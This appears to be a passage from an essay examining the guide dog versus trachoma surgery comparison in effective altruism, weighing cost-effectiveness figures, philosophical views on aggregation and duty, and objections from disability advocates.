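The surgeries do more good than the dog if the ratio is above 1. Ord's claim that choosing the dog wastes almost all of the money's value requires a larger ratio, but not a huge one. At a ratio of R, the share of value wasted is 1 − 1/R, which is 90 percent when R is 10. Ord makes a similar point about shrinking budgets. If one programme saves 1,000 lives and another saves 10,000 for the same money, switching to the second saves 9,000 more. That is nearly as good as raising the same sum again and spending it on the better programme.

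A very large ratio is useful mainly because the comparison can still hold if the estimates are wrong. GiveWell found errors in DCP2's deworming estimate that had made the treatment look about 96 times as cost-effective as it was. The table shows how much of the ratio would remain if the trachoma figures were wrong by the same factor.

| Cases prevented for the price of a dog | Value wasted by choosing the dog | Cases left after a 96-fold error |
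|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.95% | 21 |
| 400 | 99.75% | 4 |
| 40 | 97.5% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |

The ratio of 40 is unlikely to be wrong by that much again, because it is already based on an expensive operation, a low risk of blindness and frequent recurrence. Indirect effects are harder to bound. A commenter on *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* suggested that the wider benefits of helping either group, together with other doubts, might shrink a thousandfold difference to between 5 and 50. In the same discussion, Ben Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guessed that such effects could cut a hundredfold difference to thirtyfold, but said they could also increase it. These are guesses, but reductions of this size might eliminate the difference if the original ratio were 10, and would still leave a clear difference if it were 2,000.

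The claim that some charities are *thousands* of times better than others depends on the original ratio, and the corrected trachoma figures don't support that claim on their own.

Ord also relies on large ratios to answer people who care about more than total benefit. He grants that treating a million people in a fairly rich city may be worse than treating the same number spread between the city and poorer rural areas. But he doesn't think it is so much worse that 99 percent of the value is lost. By this reasoning, even a donor who thinks fairness should count for a factor of five will choose an option that does ten times as much good.

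In *Utilitarianism and the ethical foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis in resource allocation*, Marseille and Kahn (2019) suggest testing such judgements by working out how much health is lost when another value is put first. Their example is the female condom, which supporters favour partly because it gives women more control. They calculate that spending $100,000 on female condoms instead of male ones in African countries with high HIV rates leads to 92 to 118 additional infections. A funder can see from this calculation what they would be giving up, though it doesn't settle how much women's control is worth. For the guide dog, the corresponding figure is 174 cases of blindness, at the middle estimate of $230 per case.

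Fairness doesn't favour funding the guide dog, since trachoma patients are much poorer than blind Americans. Ord goes further and says that supporters of all ethical theories should agree on funding the most cost-effective health programmes, but at least one philosopher would disagree.

### Adding up benefits to different people

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines that he has a supply of a drug that six dying people need. One of them needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think he should save the five. Taurek denies that there is any such duty.

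Taurek's argument starts with the one person, whom he calls David. If David owns the drug, he may take it himself. If someone told him that five deaths would be worse than one, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him. Each of the five can say the same about their own death, but no one suffers five deaths. Taurek makes the same point about pain elsewhere in the paper: many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. He then argues that if David may save himself, Taurek may use his own drug to save David, because he cares more about David than about the others, none of whom has a right to the drug.

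A donor's $40,000 is like Taurek's drug, since neither the blind American nor anyone with trachoma has a right to it. On Taurek's view, the donor may buy the dog. A donor with no preference could toss a coin to give each side an equal chance. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* attributes this approach to Taurek and disputes it, but allows that a coin toss might be right between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, because a fair chance for everyone may matter more than one extra life. This doesn't show that the number of people is morally irrelevant.

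Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, argues against Taurek's inference that if David may save himself, anyone else may save David. Suppose a bystander can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The second stranger may be allowed to save his own arm. By Taurek's reasoning, the bystander may then also save the arm and let the first stranger die. Parfit replies that the second stranger has a reason the bystander lacks, because the arm is his. In the same way, a blind American with $40,000 may buy a guide dog for herself, but that doesn't show that a stranger may buy one for her instead of preventing 174 people from going blind.

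Many people reject Taurek's view but still don't want to add up every benefit. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a middle position, usually called limited aggregation. On this view, small benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to one, but only if each small benefit is big enough to be relevant. Preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving a young adult's life, but preventing one-day headaches cannot, however many there are. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and academics, 64 percent gave this pair of answers.

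Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, compares people one at a time to decide which benefits are relevant. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A weaker claim still counts if its holder, showing as much concern for themselves as morality permits, could reasonably put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. When a stranger's life is at stake, a claim to be saved from paraplegia counts because a person may save themselves from paraplegia instead of saving the stranger. A claim to be spared a headache does not, since nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

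Limited aggregation doesn't support funding the guide dog over surgery. Surgery that prevents blindness spares a person the whole condition, while a guide dog relieves part of it. The trachoma patient would also be blind in a poor country with little support. One such patient therefore has at least as strong a claim as the dog's recipient, and $40,000 helps many of them. Even someone who refused to add up claims and helped the person with the strongest one would fund surgery. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, discusses Joe Horton's argument that views of this kind give inconsistent results when groups are combined. That dispute doesn't matter here, because full aggregation favours surgery too.

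Voorhoeve discusses only cases where the outcomes are certain, but nobody knows which patients would have gone blind. With a 25 percent risk of blindness and a 30 percent recurrence rate, an operation reduces a patient's chance of going blind by 17.5 percentage points. If blindness would last ten years, the patient's expected gain is 1.75 years of sight. The dog was assumed to relieve the equivalent of four years of blindness, so its recipient now has the larger expected gain.

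The patients' claims still pass Voorhoeve's test. Someone with a one-in-six chance of going blind would surely be allowed to pay for their own operation before buying a stranger a guide dog. The case is harder with GiveWell's lower guess of a 5 percent risk of blindness, with half of all patients relapsing. Each operation then reduces the risk by only 2.5 percentage points, and a critic could compare that with the headaches. But the patient also has lashes scraping the eye, often for years, and relief from that isn't a small benefit.

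There is also a case for ignoring the uncertainty. At the mid-range values, a thousand operations prevent about 175 people from going completely blind. Marseille and Kahn argue that favouring people whom a funder can identify over "statistical" ones is a failure of imagination, since every statistical victim is a particular person to family and friends.

### From better to required

Even if the surgeries do far more good, someone who controls a health budget may have no right to spend it on them. Taurek describes an army doctor with a little of a drug left, who owes it to five soldiers even if a foreign friend needs it. A manager in an American public health service owes a similar duty to Americans. Ord accepts such limits, though he would like officials to consider a wider range of options. A private donor usually has no such duties.

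An article quoted in the 2017 forum discussion called the comparison a false choice because people can fund both guide dogs and prevention. A society can, and probably should, fund both. But each dollar can be spent only once, and a donor with $80,000 who spends the first $40,000 on surgeries faces the same choice with the second. The answer changes only when extra money stops producing extra operations. There are still 1.2 million people waiting for trichiasis surgery, but GiveWell has worried that a shortage of surgeons, not money, may limit how many eye operations charities can do.

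Saying that buying the dog is *wrong* is a further step. Most people think that nobody has to give away $40,000. *Whether and Where to Give* (Pummer 2016), which opens with the guide dog comparison, argues that a donor who does give it still may not choose just any decent charity. About half of the more than 300 people Theron Pummer asked found it plausible that the donor may, which seems to follow from having no duty to give the money.

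Pummer imagines two runaway trains, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. You can stop either train by putting your arm on the track, but you will lose the arm. Losing an arm is such a great sacrifice that you are allowed to do nothing. If you do put your arm on a track, though, it seems wrong to save the one person and let the hundred die, because saving the hundred would have required no greater sacrifice. Pummer concludes that it is wrong to choose a much worse act when a better one requires no extra sacrifice from you and everything else is equal.

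This has an awkward consequence, which Horton (2017) calls *The All or Nothing Problem*. In Horton's example, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose both arms. Saving neither is permissible, while saving only one seems wrong. Together, these judgements suggest that you should save neither child rather than just one, which is absurd. Applied to charity, they suggest a donor should keep the money rather than pay for a dog. Horton's solution is that the sacrifice excuses only people who are unwilling to make it. Anyone willing to lose their arms should save both children, and a donor willing to give $40,000 should give it where it does much more good.

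McMahan (2018) disagrees about most charitable giving. He argues that you must prevent the greater harm if you have already made the sacrifice needed to help, but may generally prevent the lesser one if you haven't, as is usually the case for donors. But the person in Pummer's example hasn't made the sacrifice yet either, and saving one stranger instead of a hundred still looks wrong. Accepting McMahan's view therefore means giving up a strong intuition. Neither side disputes that the surgeries are the better choice.

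Pummer's principle applies only when the better option requires no greater sacrifice from the donor, and he counts giving up personal projects and relationships as a sacrifice. He allows a donor to choose a cause close to their heart, such as fighting blindness, over one that does slightly more good. This doesn't justify choosing the guide dog over trachoma surgery, because both options fight blindness. A donor whose husband relies on a guide dog has a better excuse, but it has to be stronger when surgery does 174 times as much good than when it does twice as much.

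Some donors' ties to the people they help involve a debt. When a mailing list for guide dog users discussed Singer's talk in 2013, one member thought it easy to argue for giving dogs to veterans who had lost their sight serving the country, and asked why donors should pay for anyone else. The Newman's Own Foundation had given $450,000 to pair dogs with blinded veterans, roughly enough for nine dogs. A gift like that can be a way of repaying veterans for their service, which the comparison leaves out.

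A philanthropy adviser quoted in the New York Times article that prompted the discussion made the more practical point that donors don't commit wholeheartedly to causes that don't move them. If someone would otherwise give nothing, funding a guide dog is clearly better.

### The disability objection

Some guide dog users disliked the comparison for reasons unrelated to the ratio. *Comments and Notes on Assistance Dogs* (2013), a message to a mailing list on blindness and the law, praised Singer's work against disease but said that his remarks reflected the medical model of disability, which treats disability as a defect to cure. The writer pointed out that many eye conditions have no cure, so people who have them need support and services. Everyone in a society relies on some kind of support, and the writer thought it hypocritical to object only when disabled people receive it.

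The point about incurable blindness is correct, and it applies to trachoma too, although Singer spoke of a cure in his talk. But it doesn't show that a guide dog is the best use of a donation, because blind people in poor countries also need support and usually get less of it.

Forum critics in 2017 worried instead that the comparison asks an audience to take something away from a disadvantaged group that is used to hearing it costs too much. One commenter said that a speaker could choose from countless pairs of causes, so choosing disabled people as the losers looks like prejudice even when it isn't. The commenter preferred examples in which listeners give up something of their own, like the ruined suit in Singer's story about rescuing a drowning child. Another commenter replied that the world's poorest people often suffer worse discrimination than blind people in rich countries.

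Singer replied that he didn't understand the charge of "ableism", or prejudice against disabled people. If ableism is like racism or sexism, he argued, then we shouldn't regard being able to see as better than being blind. But if blind people are no worse off, he asked, why provide them with guide dogs? He thought it more sensible to say that blind people are at a disadvantage and need help. Disability activists who accept this, he argued, would surely agree that it is better to save 400 people from that disadvantage than to help one person cope with it a little better, especially if the 400 live in a developing country with far less social support. Singer asked anyone who saw a mistake in this argument to explain it, and said that otherwise he would keep using the example.

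The best answer came from a commenter who accepted the cost-effectiveness argument. The commenter warned that some listeners will take the comparison to mean that helping people live well while blind is inherently a less worthy cause than preventing or removing impairments. Singer doesn't need that claim, so the commenter suggested that he compare two more similar kinds of help. Singer replied by asking whether a blind person would find it hard to choose between sight and a guide dog. Most probably wouldn't, but the commenter was objecting to a general ranking of causes, and a particular guide dog can be poor value even if helping blind people is not a lesser cause.

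Singer's dilemma also leaves out the view, common among disability activists, that much of the disadvantage of blindness comes from streets, jobs and services designed for sighted people. On that view, blind people can deserve guide dogs even if blindness itself is not a misfortune.

A comparison between two kinds of help for blind people would make the same point about cost without ranking prevention above support. If a white cane costs about $40, the price of one guide dog would buy 1,000 canes for blind people in poor countries. The true number is lower, because training people to use the canes would add to the cost.

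### Whether to keep using the example

Defenders of the original version think a short talk needs a vivid case. One forum commenter argued that Singer's job at TED was to make people confront cost-effectiveness, and that an audience would stop listening if he went through the number of operations per case of blindness prevented. Another said the example had helped draw them to effective altruism, and they had since given at least 10 percent of their income.

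Others had seen the comparison do harm. A student organiser ran a workshop on objections to effective altruism and found that committed members felt misled once they learned how uncertain the figures were. Another commenter had stopped using the example in introductory talks because it put people off. People who are put off tend to leave, so a movement hears more from those its examples persuaded. These are all anecdotes, so they can't show which effect is larger.

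Errors also multiply as people repeat a simplified claim. The 2013 message on blindness and the law quotes TED's blog as saying that the money could cure people of blindness from glaucoma, a different disease whose damage doctors cannot reverse. If the point is just as strong at 40, a speaker can use that number without weakening the argument.

Todd offered Singer three substitutes. An American graduate earns about 100 times as much as someone who receives cash from the charity GiveDirectly, so a dollar does roughly 100 times as much good for the recipient as for the graduate if its value falls in proportion to income. Governments of rich countries often spend more than $1 million to save a life, over 130 times the $7,500 that GiveWell then estimated it cost to prevent a death with malaria nets. Britain's National Health Service pays for most treatments that cost less than £20,000 per year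 of healthy life, and the same benefit costs a few hundred dollars in poor countries.

These figures have better support than the trachoma ratio, but a later commenter pointed out that the first depends on a theory about the value of money and the other two describe what governments will pay. None of them compares a charity with another that does much more good, as the guide dog comparison does.

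Cataract surgery fits the comparison better because it restores sight. GiveWell's *Update on our views on cataract surgery* (2017) estimated very roughly that reversing one case of severe visual impairment costs $1,000, including the cost of finding patients who would not otherwise have come. GiveWell chose a figure towards the high end of its range, partly because its estimates tend to become less favourable as it studies a programme more closely. Singer calculated that, at this figure, the price of one guide dog would still cover 40 cases.

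GiveWell had set trachoma surgery aside because the evidence on blindness and recurrence was weak. In the comments, a staff member admitted that this might have been a mistake, since it had not counted the pain that surgery relieves.

GiveWell then spoke to 17 organisations that work on cataract surgery, looking for one that it could evaluate and perhaps recommend. By January 2018 it had put the project on hold. It had found no good way to measure how many operations a charity caused that would not have happened anyway. Its later work on vision included a randomised trial of eyeglasses, according to *Seeing Clearly*, a review of its research on the subject.

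Jeff Kaufman, who used a cataract version of the comparison in 2012, wrote in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* that effective altruists had mostly stopped using the comparison by 2023. It still circulates elsewhere. Duncan's *Morality, Money and Intense Mathematics*, an undated article that was on a financial technology news site in March 2026, begins by comparing a $40,000 guide dog with saving about 400 people from blindness.

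Kaufman objects that an example should lead to a charity the speaker can recommend. A listener who wants to pay for the cheap eye operations will ask where to donate, and there was no well-evaluated charity to name. The closest he found was vitamin A supplements from Helen Keller International, which GiveWell recommends mainly because they prevent deaths. Two pills cost about $2.70, but only about one in 1,100 recipients would otherwise go blind, so preventing a case of blindness costs about $3,000. At that price, $40,000 would prevent about 13 cases, in addition to preventing deaths.
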